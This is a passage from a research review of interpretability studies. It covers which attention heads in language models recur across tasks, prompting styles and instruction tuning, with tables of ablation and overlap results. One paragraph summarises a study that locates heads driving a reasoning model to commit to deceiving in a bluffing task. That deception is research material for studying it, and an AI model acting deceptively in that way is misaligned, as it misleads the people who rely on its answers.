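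Part of the gap between the two papers' cosines comes from their sign conventions. Genadi and colleagues compare a direction pointing towards sycophancy with one pointing towards truth, so their cosine of −0.22 means that moving towards truth is a slight move away from sycophancy. Pandey's two directions both point towards a false claim. With the signs matched, Genadi and colleagues' value becomes 0.22, which is still lower than Pandey's averages of 0.43 to 0.81 but doesn't contradict them. The methods also differ, because Genadi and colleagues compare probe weights and Pandey compares average outputs. Probe weights vary with the training sample, which would lower the cosine even between two probes for the same behaviour.

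The larger difference is in what each study contrasts. Pandey compares prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right, and reads the heads before the model replies. This finds heads that respond to a false claim, whether or not the model then agrees with it. Judging a statement true or false also involves checking a claim, so one would expect a high overlap. Genadi and colleagues compare cases in which the user always doubts a correct answer and only the model's response differs. Their probes may also pick up wording, since in their examples the model apologises when it gives in.

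Another explanation Pandey offers is that the earlier study used different prompt formats for different tasks, while the newer study used identical templates for both. However, the templates Pandey lists are the same only within each task. One has a user asking whether an answer is correct, and the other asks whether a statement is true or false.

Work on the residual stream fits the explanation based on contrasts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and events in fiction. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but barely beat guessing on sycophancy, which they defined as the model changing its answer to match the user's. By contrast, Pandey's sycophancy probes, trained on whether the user was right, detected false statements in three of four models.

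Pandey suggests that Ying and colleagues' probes failed because training on the full residual stream picks up task-specific features. But Pandey's successful probes were also trained on the residual stream, so the choice of contrast seems a better explanation.

A common signal may exist even when probes transfer poorly. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together, it worked on all of them, much as Liu and colleagues' probe had improved with more varied datasets. However, steering along the most general directions slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it, so the model may not use a signal even if a probe can detect it across all these kinds.

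Heads selected by the model's behaviour can still carry over between settings. *The Point of No Return* (2026) used a single bluffing task to select heads that affect whether a reasoning model commits to deceiving, then kept the same heads for three or four other deception tasks. Replacing their outputs with outputs from honest runs had a larger effect than any of the controls in every model, though the size varied. On the original task, the effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 57.6%, compared with 12.4% for random heads from the same layers. It was still 32.5% when the replacement outputs were shuffled between examples, so much of the effect does not depend on using an honest run of the same example.

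## Which kinds of heads recur across tasks, and which change with the task?

Heads that do a general job, such as finding a passage and copying from it, tend to recur across tasks. Heads that help a model choose between particular answers vary more. Removing a few heads can damage one skill, such as mathematics, while leaving most others intact. Even when the task stays the same, most of a model's top heads change if the prompt gives an instruction instead of examples. Some of the apparent specialization comes from scores that favour heads active in only one task.

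### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Much of the evidence comes from studies of in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt without further training. For example, given the prompt "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", it should output "Cairo". Researchers have proposed two kinds of head to explain this ability.

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Santiago" followed "Chile" once, the head makes "Santiago" more likely after the next "Chile". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) measures this using sequences of 50 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. A head's induction score is the share of its attention during the repeat that goes to the token after the current token's first occurrence. The score doesn't depend on the task,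 so each model has one list of induction heads for all tasks.

A function-vector head carries information about which task the examples show. Todd and colleagues score each head by shuffling the answers in the examples and measuring how far the head's average output restores the right answer. Adding the top heads' average outputs gives a function vector, which can make the model do the task with no examples.

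Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5% to 15% in the other five. These percentages are coarse, since 2% of the smallest model's 48 heads is a single head. In most of the models, function-vector heads were still at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Some heads were induction heads early in training and became function-vector heads later, but none changed in the other direction.

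Function-vector heads carry over to new tasks. Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's score over 26 tasks, then ablated the top heads and tested the models on 19 other tasks. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating random heads. Ablating induction heads also reduced accuracy, but mostly because some of them were also function-vector heads. When they left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters.

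Averaging over 26 tasks favours heads that are useful for many of them. The experiment therefore shows that widely shared heads exist and matter, but not that most of the top heads for any single task are widely shared.

### Recognising the possible answers and choosing between them

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) splits in-context learning into two parts. Task recognition means working out the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". Task learning means working out which of them fits a given text. A model that could do only the first would always reply with a valid label but would have to guess which one.

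They score heads by what they write to the residual stream at the last token. Each possible answer y has a vector w(y) in the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens. If a is the head's output and P projects it onto the space spanned by the vectors of all the possible answers, the two scores are:

recognition = ‖P a‖

learning = average over wrong answers y′ of a · (w(y\*) − w(y′)), divided by ‖P a‖

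Here y\* is the correct answer. A head has a high recognition score if it writes a lot in the space of possible answers, and a high learning score if much of what it writes there favours y\*.

Ablation supports the distinction. In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of replies that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10%.

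Yang and colleagues then compared the top 3% of heads across seven text-classification datasets in six models. Recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while learning heads varied much more. A further experiment, which gives numbers for both kinds of head, shows that the difference is one of degree. Each prompt combined two tasks, naming a country's capital and then giving the opposite of an adjective. The Jaccard similarity between the tasks was 0.34 for recognition heads and 0.19 for learning heads. These values correspond to 26 and 16 shared heads in sets of 51, where chance would give two or three. Almost a third of the learning heads were therefore shared, about as many as between the most similar tasks in LoFiT.

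Depth may explain some of the agreement between recognition heads. In Llama 3 8B, they are at layer 26 of 32 on average, compared with layer 17 for learning heads. Yang and colleagues calculate their chance baseline over the whole model, so it doesn't account for sets that draw on the same few layers.

A more direct test used recognition heads from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences that the model labels as positive or negative. Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of these heads and tested the model on six other datasets. MR also asks for the sentiment of film reviews. RTE, CB and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, TREC asks what type of question the model has been given, and SUBJ asks whether a sentence is subjective. Their summary describes the effects on five of the six:

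| Model | Effect of removing SST-2's recognition heads |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy and valid labels near zero on RTE, CB and MR; smaller falls on TREC and SNLI |
| Yi-34B | Large effect on SNLI instead of MR |
| Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | Similar to the Llama models, but weaker overall |

The MR result is weak evidence because MR has the same two labels as SST-2. RTE and CB are better evidence, since their labels are words such as "true" and "false". But the choice of labels doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the Llama models lost much more on CB than on SNLI, which has identical labels and prompt wording.

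The same recognition heads can matter for two different tasks with word labels, but not for one task after its labels change from words to digits. When Yang and colleagues replaced "negative" with 0 and "positive" with 1, removing the recognition heads found with the original labels had little effect on Llama 3 8B, so their term "task-invariant" goes too far.

Yang and colleagues also report that recognition heads overlap strongly with induction heads. This is compatible with the low overlap between induction and function-vector heads, because the two studies measure induction differently. Yang and colleagues sum a head's attention to the labels in the prompt's examples, whereas Yin and Steinhardt use repeated random tokens. A head that attends to the labels will often write information about them, so we should expect some overlap with recognition heads.

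### The same task given as examples or as an instruction

If the task alone determined which heads matter, different prompts for the same task should select the same heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on 50 simple tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*. They presented each task through either ten examples or an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city".

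For prompts with examples, they scored heads with the function-vector test. For prompts with instructions, they adapted the test by replacing the instruction with text that reveals nothing about the task, such as random tokens, a Wikipedia passage or an instruction for another task. They then measured how much each head's average output under the real instruction restored the right answer. In each model, they averaged each head's scores over tasks and kept the top 20 heads for each way of prompting.

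The two sets shared 7 of 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 of 20 in Llama-3.1-8B, with the same counts in the base and instruction-tuned versions. Chance would give less than one shared head in either model, so the sets are related, but most of the heads differ. In the 8B models, the head sets for one task presented in two ways overlap less (a Jaccard similarity of 0.11) than those Yang and colleagues found for capitals and opposites, even for learning heads. This comparison is rough because the scores and cut-offs differ.

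Davidson and colleagues also built mixed function vectors, taking the heads from one prompting method and their average outputs from the other. All of them performed worse than the matched versions. Accuracy usually fell less when instruction heads were combined with outputs from example prompts than in the reverse case. They attribute this to the effects of individual heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instruction heads raised the probability of the right answer by 0.0037 on average in prompts with examples, while example heads raised it by only 0.0019 in prompts with instructions.

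However, the heads they replaced also differ in strength. In the same model, example heads raised the probability by 0.0147 in prompts with examples, while instruction heads raised it by only 0.0067 in prompts with instructions. Instruction heads therefore had 25% of the example heads' effect in prompts with examples, and example heads had 28% of the instruction heads' effect in prompts with instructions. In the base Llama-3.2-3B, the shares were 21% and 50%. Relative to the heads they replaced, example heads transferred better in all four models, so the individual effects don't explain the difference in accuracy.

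Post-training changed the instruction heads more than it changed their overlap with the example heads. In the base models, heads selected only for instructions were on average several layers deeper than those selected only for examples, but in the instruction-tuned models the two groups were at almost the same depth. Function vectors from instructions also worked better after post-training. In OLMo-2-7B, a fully open model with published training stages, they improved after training on example responses and again after training on preferences, but hardly changed in the final reinforcement-learning stage.

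Post-training did not make the shared heads' outputs for examples and for instructions more similar. Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training creates another way to infer the task instead of adapting the heads that already respond to examples. The shift in depth fits that idea, but they have not traced how the new heads work.

### Heads that find and copy information

Retrieval heads attend to the part of a long text that contains the answer and carry its content to the token where the model is writing. In the broadest test of whether they transfer between tasks, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues (*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, 2026) built eight fact-extraction tasks from the annual reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They ranked the heads separately for each task in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then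 ablated each task's top heads in turn and measured accuracy on all eight tasks, which gives an eight-by-eight matrix for each model.

Within each model, ablating the heads selected for one task also hurt performance on many of the others. The heads also carried information about the answer. After an ablation, restoring the retrieval heads' original outputs recovered between a substantial part and nearly all of the lost log-probability of the right answer. Restoring the outputs of random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads in the same layers did not. This is good evidence that each model uses a shared pool of heads for these tasks.

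Anand and colleagues also compared the matrices between models. The damage done by each task's heads in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another, while the damage to each tested task explained 18% to 59%. The effect of an ablation may therefore depend partly on how easily the tested task is disrupted. Similarly, in LoFiT, models did well on CLUTRR whichever task the heads came from.

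All eight tasks involve finding a fact in the same type of document. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) covers more varied tasks and finds that retrieval scores over all heads are much less similar between question answering and a summarising task than among the question-answering tasks. Even within the summarising task, the heads that attend to a document's number for a citation differ from those that attend to the text the model is summarising. Retrieval scores for realistic tasks and their artificial versions had cosine similarities above 0.66, except when the artificial version used only symbols. Retrieval heads seem to recur when the model has to retrieve the same kind of information.

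Some heads also recur across image tasks. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* identifies heads that attend to the image region a phrase refers to. Masking the top 20 lowered accuracy at locating objects by up to 80 percentage points across four models, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. The same heads also mattered for questions about attributes, positions and counting.

Copying can be useful for tasks that look very different. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examines six layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B on tasks that contain no natural language. Removing head 28 in layer 27 had the largest effect on both copying a sequence and adding binary numbers. This head also copies tokens in ordinary English text. Matching pairs of items depended most on a different head in the same layer. But after retraining, the system could match items without the heads identified earlier, so the head that matters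 most for a task is not always the only one that could perform it.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium and found that about 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them.

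The main difference was in the heads that suppress the wrong name in the first task. These heads did little in the second task, and the model often picked the colour of the wrong object. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit behave like the name circuit, which raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is stronger evidence than the overlap figure because it shows that the rest of the circuit can use the missing step when it is supplied. The two tasks are fairly similar, though, since both require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

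### Translation: the same heads with different outputs

A translation needs to be in the right language and to have the right meaning. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for the heads responsible for each. They gave models five example translations and spoiled the examples in one of two ways. To find language heads, they replaced the example translations with correct ones in a mixture of languages. To find translation heads, they kept the language but replaced the translations with unrelated sentences. The score for head h is

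Δ(h) = log p(y | spoiled prompt, with h's average output on intact prompts) − log p(y | spoiled prompt)

where y is the next correct token. A high score means that the head's normal output restores much of what the spoiled examples removed.

Language heads and translation heads overlapped little. The top 5% of each had a Jaccard similarity of 0.13 in Gemma-3-12B and typically below 0.2 in the other models. At 0.13, about 23% of the heads in each set are also in the other, compared with 5% by chance.

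Yet both sets stayed largely the same across 20 translation directions, between English and ten other languages. A single head can help the model choose French in one prompt and Swahili in another, so these experiments support specialization by function much more than by language.

Some heads' outputs change more than others' with the translation direction. In Gemma-3-12B, the top language head's average outputs for two directions were similar mainly when the directions had the same target language or closely related ones, such as Spanish and Portuguese. The top translation head's outputs were similar for most pairs of directions, with cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.9. When Lasnier and colleagues steered the model with language vectors for one direction and translation vectors from another, it translated about as well as when both came from the same direction. Wolof, which the model handles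 badly, was an exception.

Ablation confirmed that the two sets of heads do different things. When the model translated from English, removing 1% of language heads made it mix several languages in one sentence. When it translated into English, it still wrote in English without them, and removing translation heads did more damage. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to English being the model's default language. So a language head that ranks near the top for both directions can be essential for one and almost unnecessary for the other.

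### Heads for mathematics, code and other skills

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, provide some of the clearest evidence for specialized heads. They ablate many random groups of heads and use the resulting scores to estimate what each head contributes. If Φ is a table showing which heads were off in each test, x holds the unknown effect of removing each head, and y holds the model's scores, then apart from a constant for normal performance

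y = Φx + ε

where ε covers noise and interactions between heads. With more heads than tests, this has many solutions. An L1 penalty picks one in which most heads have no effect, which is reasonable if only a few heads matter. The method needed 100 to 200 tests in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1,024 to remove each head once.

Setting the top five heads for GSM8K to zero lowered accuracy on those mathematics problems by 41 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 61 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only one point in each model. Code was less localized in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing five heads lowered the score on a programming benchmark by 12 points, compared with 35 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

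The mathematics heads carried over between datasets. These are the changes in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Heads selected on | GSM8K | Simple arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Simple arithmetic | −37.2 | −67.2 | −0.2 |

Removing the heads selected on one dataset lowered performance on the other nearly as much as removing the other dataset's own heads did. Only two of the five heads were the same, but removing just two of the GSM8K heads lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Earlier research had found that, in arithmetic, one of these two heads mainly attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. The ablation results show that a couple of heads account for most of the drop in performance, so an overlap of two in five is more substantial than the count suggests.

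The remaining heads are much less certain. With 100 tests, the method recovered on average only a third of the top five heads found by removing heads one at a time. Bair and colleagues note that the selected heads are necessary but not sufficient, because a model with only those heads performed badly.

The study found a few heads that affect many skills, called universal heads. Removing head 29 in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks, but hardly changed the average for rhyming and swearing. Without this head, the model often repeated itself or gave every answer option a very low probability, so the lower scores may reflect a general breakdown more than a loss specific to mathematics or code. When removing a head lowers scores on several tasks, those tasks may therefore appear to share skills even if they only need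 the model to function normally.

Which heads recur also depends on model size and question format. In Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity depended on the same one or two heads. Removing one of these heads reduced accuracy on these tests and MMLU to near chance without affecting the other general benchmarks. All these tests use the same multiple-choice format, so the head probably handles the format rather than the knowledge. Bair and colleagues found no comparable head in Llama-3.1-8B.

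### Scores that favour specialized heads

Bair and colleagues removed the universal heads from their lists before measuring specialization. That makes sense for finding the heads specific to mathematics, but the remaining sets will overlap less between tasks than the original rankings did, so the low overlap can't show how much the tasks share.

Some scores have the same preference built in. *CASS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) selects heads to improve model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models into one by adding their weight changes to the base model. Changes from different tasks can interfere, so CASS keeps only those in the heads and MLP neurons most relevant to each task. It scores each neuron by the average size of its contribution to the residual stream. The most active fifth of neurons in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct differed almost completely across coding, mathematics,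 instruction-following and safety.

Li and colleagues found the size of the output unsuitable for scoring heads because many heads are active in every task. They instead score each head by how far its contribution to one task differs from its average over all tasks. Adding CASS improved all eight merging methods they tested on 20 image-classification tasks, by 0.3 to 5 percentage points. However, this score lowers the overlap between tasks by design, because it gives little weight to heads that contribute similarly to every task.

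The effect is easiest to see with two tasks. If a head contributes s₁ to the first and s₂ to the second, its average is (s₁ + s₂)/2, and its deviations from that average are

(s₁ − s₂)/2 and (s₂ − s₁)/2

With two tasks, a head's scores are always negatives of each other, because each score measures the head's contribution relative to its own average across the tasks. If only heads with positive scores are selected, the two sets will have no heads in common, even if the same heads contribute most to both tasks. With four tasks, a head can be above its average on up to three, so some overlap is possible, but a head that contributes equally to all four scores zero.

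The learning score used by Yang and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. It divides by the recognition score, which lowers the ranking of heads with large recognition scores and makes the two sets more distinct. Dividing by a small number can also make the score noisy, which may be one reason learning heads vary so much between datasets. Also ranking the heads by the score before division would show how much of that variation comes from the tasks.

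## Does instruction tuning keep the same heads important?

In the small models that researchers have compared, most of the heads that matter for a task in the base model still matter after instruction tuning, even when the tuned model behaves quite differently. Training on long chains of reasoning may bring many more heads into use, but the evidence for that is weaker than it first looks. Researchers have rarely tested transfer directly by selecting heads in a base model and then using them in its tuned version.

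### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

*Rewired or Gated?*, from September 2026, compares base and instruction-tuned models on prompts that contain a false statement. One prompt states that the official language of Afghanistan is French and then begins the same sentence again. The model can finish it with "French", from the prompt, or with "Persian", learned in pretraining. Earlier research traced this choice to a few heads in the later layers. Context heads push the model towards the answer in the prompt, and memory heads push it towards the memorised one.

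The study asks whether instruction tuning replaces these heads, which it calls rewiring, or keeps them and changes how strongly they act, which it calls gating. It uses three pairs of models and 764 prompts (870 for Gemma). In one version of each prompt, the false claim is a single bare sentence. In the other, it is a short passage with invented supporting evidence. These are the percentages of prompts on which the model gave the false answer:

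| Model pair | Bare sentence, base | Bare sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning made the models much less likely to repeat a bare false claim, but they still accepted false claims presented with some apparent evidence nearly every time. Bare claims are a good test case because such a large change in behavior must come from a change inside the models.

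To find the heads responsible, the researchers took the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers:

L = score(answer in the prompt) − score(memorised answer)

They then used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each head's output would change L. This gives every head a saliency score, whose sign shows which answer the head favours.

Their decision rule counts a Jaccard similarity above 0.6 as high overlap and one below 0.3 as low, thresholds they fixed in advance. If behaviour changes a lot and head overlap is high, the verdict is gating. Edge overlap can then show the kind of gating but can't overturn the verdict. If the overlap of both heads and edges is low, the verdict is rewiring. When each list contains the top ten heads, high overlap means that the lists share at least eight, and low overlap means that they share four or fewer.

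### How many of the heads stay on the list?

The table gives the number of heads that the base and tuned models share, the mean Jaccard similarity over the two lists, and the similarity of the top 50 edges:

| Model pair | Context heads shared | Memory heads shared | Mean head similarity | Edge similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
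| Gemma-3-4B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The study classifies all three pairs as gating. It finds that the edges also stayed the same for Llama, but calls the edge result ambiguous for Qwen and Gemma. The edge figures depend heavily on the cut-off.

Qwen's mean is 0.603, just above the 0.6 threshold, and one fewer shared head on either list would have put it below. Its memory heads alone are at 0.54. But seven or eight shared heads out of ten is still far more than expected by chance. In each of the three models, two random lists would share less than one head on average, even if both were drawn only from the upper half of the network, where most of these heads are.

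The study doesn't report how closely the heads selected with different prompts match within one model, so tuning may change the lists even less than these figures suggest.

The shared heads mostly keep their roles as well. A separate index compares how strongly each head promotes the prompt's answer and the memorised one, and only two or three heads in each model pair change which answer they promote more. The heads also stay at similar depths, with their median layer shifting by at most two.

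The number of heads that the base and tuned models share doesn't track how much tuning changes behaviour. When Gemma sees the false claim as a bare sentence, tuning changes its behaviour by 50 percentage points, and the two models share nine of their ten highest-scoring heads. When the claim comes with evidence, tuning hardly affects Gemma's answers, yet the models share only eight. Llama's base and tuned models share eight in both cases. This fits the idea that tuning changes how strongly the heads act, but it also means we can't use high overlap to predict whether two models will behave alike.

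### Removing the context heads

The researchers also tested whether the heads affect the answers. They replaced the outputs of five context heads with their averages and compared the result with ten random sets of five heads from the upper half of the network. The changes below are in percentage points. The last column divides the drop by the share of false answers before the ablation:

| Model | False answers before | Change, context heads | Change, random heads | Share of false answers removed |
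|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 67.5 | −31 | 0 | 46% |
| Llama, tuned | 26.3 | −10 | −1 | 38% |
| Qwen, base | 64.5 | −41 | −3 | 64% |
| Qwen, tuned | 22.0 | −12 | +2 | 55% |
| Gemma, base | 87.0 | −83 | 0 | 95% |
| Gemma, tuned | 36.9 | −34 | 0 | 92% |

The drops are much smaller in the tuned models, mostly because those models gave fewer false answers to begin with. As a share of false answers, the effect is nearly as large after tuning as before. This is the study's best evidence that a few context heads do the same job in both versions.

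It is less clear whether changes in these heads cause the new behaviour. If the tuned models give the memorised answer more often because their memory heads have become stronger, removing those heads should undo much of the change. Tuning had lowered false answers by 41 points in Llama, 43 in Qwen and 50 in Gemma, and removing five memory heads from the tuned models raised them by 4, 15 and 25 points. Other memory heads or the MLPs may account for the rest. A more direct test would copy these heads' outputs from the base model into the tuned one and see whether the old behaviour returns. The study leaves this kind of patching between models to future work.

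### Do the results show that tools will transfer?

*Rewired or Gated?* concludes from the overlap that methods for steering or pruning heads in a base model should work directly on its tuned version, but the researchers did not try such a method on both models. The ablations don't settle it either, because the paper doesn't say whether the five heads removed from each tuned model were selected in its base model or in the tuned model itself. The two sets probably share most of their heads, since the top-ten lists are so similar. Settling it would require selecting five heads in the base model, removing them from the tuned model, and comparing the damage with that from removing the tuned model's own top five.

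The prompts also lacked the chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Giving both models in each pair exactly the same text is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the changed weights. However, people almost always use tuned models with a chat template, which might make other heads important.

The range of models and questions is narrow too. The models have three or four billion parameters, every answer is a single token, and about 70% of the Llama and Qwen prompts ask which sport an athlete plays. A base model's context heads are a reasonable first choice to try in its tuned version, but they still need checking there.

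### Entity tracking: running the base model's circuit in tuned models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, had already tested a base model's heads in tuned models, on a different task. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as "the apple is in Box F", and the model must say what one box contains. In LLaMA-7B, they found a circuit of 72 heads, counting a head once for each token position where it matters. Some heads work out where in the list the correct object appears. Others carry that position to the end of the prompt, where 40 "value fetcher" heads use it to attend to the object and copy it.

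They then ran this circuit in three models trained further from LLaMA-7B. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on arithmetic. In each model, they kept the 72 heads and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. They also found a larger circuit in Goat and ran that in all four models. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Whole model | LLaMA's circuit only | Goat's circuit only |
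|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66 | 66 | 77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 | 76 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 | 81 |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 | 79 |

Random circuits of the same size as LLaMA's scored about zero. LLaMA's heads were enough for almost the full accuracy of Vicuna, the instruction-tuned model. They also retained 88% to 89% of the accuracy of the two arithmetic models, which is good evidence of transfer because those models had become much better at the task. Vicuna's result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because tuning barely changed its accuracy on this task, so there was little reason to expect it to need different heads.

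A comparison of the lists alone would have given a very different impression. Goat's circuit has 175 heads and includes 54 of LLaMA's 72. The Jaccard similarity is therefore

54 / (72 + 175 − 54) = 0.28

which is "low" under the rule in *Rewired or Gated?*. FLoat's circuit has the same size and also includes 54 of LLaMA's heads. Most of the apparent difference comes from the sizes of the circuits. Even if Goat's circuit had included all 72, the similarity would have been only 0.41.

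Prakash and colleagues take the larger circuits as a sign that training added new heads to the task, but the difference in size depends partly on how many heads they chose to start with. Their method ranks heads without setting a cut-off, and they started with 90 for LLaMA and 200 for each of the arithmetic models before removing the ones that contributed little. Goat's circuit also raised LLaMA's accuracy from 66% to 77%, so at least some of the additional heads could already help with the task before arithmetic training.

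Copying heads' outputs from the tuned models into LLaMA while it read the same prompt also showed where the improvement came from. Copying the value fetchers' outputs was enough to raise LLaMA to the accuracy of Goat and FLoat. The tuned heads were therefore carrying better information in a form that the base model could still use. This is much stronger evidence than any overlap score that the tuned models use an improved version of the same mechanism.

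### Arithmetic: the same heads with different connections

In those experiments, the models could do the task reasonably well before further training. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that the base model was bad at, such as adding, completing number sequences and finding least common multiples. They trained Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on each task separately. On sums with numbers up to 300, this raised accuracy from 18.3% to as much as 80.5%.

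They extracted a circuit at each of several points in training and measured how much it changed from one point to the next:

change rate = average over steps of (parts added or removed) / (parts in the first circuit)

On the three highlighted tasks, edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes, which are the heads and MLPs that the edges connect. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers.

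Part of that gap follows from how the circuits are built. A head stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so a circuit can lose many edges before it loses a head. Still, the edge changes seem to mark where training is useful. When Wang and colleagues gave more trainable parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on these sums reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random.

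A reused list of heads is likely to remain relevant even after the model is trained on a hard new task. But what those heads receive from other heads may change, so an offset vector or steering strength chosen for the base model may no longer suit them. *Rewired or Gated?* also found lower overlap for edges than for heads in all three model pairs. However, training on one kind of sum is very different from instruction tuning, which covers many tasks at once.

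### Retrieval heads in base and chat models

Retrieval heads are the best candidates for heads that survive tuning, since almost any assistant has to find and copy information from its prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for them by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model a question about it. A head counts as copying a token if, while the model is writing that token, the head attends most to the same token in the hidden sentence. The head's score is

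retrieval score = (tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copies) / (tokens in the hidden sentence)

averaged over about 600 tests per model. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero, and only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1. Newer work such as *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses this score.

Retrieval scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 between base models and their descendants, including the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-14B, and below 0.1 between models from different families. Because most heads score close to zero, the correlation depends mainly on the few strong retrieval heads, which are the ones an intervention would use. It doesn't measure how many of the top heads are the same in both models.

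Wu and colleagues also found that masking the top 50 heads reduced performance on the hidden-sentence test to below 50% in every model they tested, while masking random heads reduced it much less. These experiments don't show whether a chat model depends on the heads selected in its base model, but with correlations this high, it would be surprising if it didn't depend on most of them.

### Do new heads appear in reasoning models?

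The main counter-evidence comes from models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared the circuits of Qwen2.5-Math models with those of versions that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger reasoning model, R1. About two thirds of the heads in the original circuits were still active after this training, but many other heads had become active too.

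They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways and extracted a circuit every 100 steps. Training on written solutions steadily added heads, most of which stayed. Reinforcement learning added only a few at a time, and many dropped out again as the reward rose and fell. In a small Llama model, however, reinforcement learning eventually added many more heads, so this difference between the two kinds of training may depend on the model.

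These results provide little evidence about instruction tuning, because the starting models were already instruction-tuned. The comparison may also reflect differences in writing style, because Park and colleagues built each model's circuit from text in that model's own style. The original model's prompts contained openings such as "To determine the", while the reasoning model's contained openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". A head might appear only in the reasoning model's circuit because it responds to that style, even if training hardly changed the head.

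Their own experiment with Qwen3-8B shows that a change of prompt can add heads without any training. The template turns the model's explicit reasoning on or off, and the weights are the same in both modes. Turning reasoning off brought many additional heads into the circuit. Running both the original and the reasoning model on identical text would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training.

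The ablations don't make a strong case for the new heads either. Park and colleagues set five to ten heads to zero in two of the DeepSeek models. They tried heads found only in the reasoning model's circuit, heads found only in the original model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions:

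| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | New reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Original model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | New reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
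| 7B | Original model's heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | TriviaQA heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

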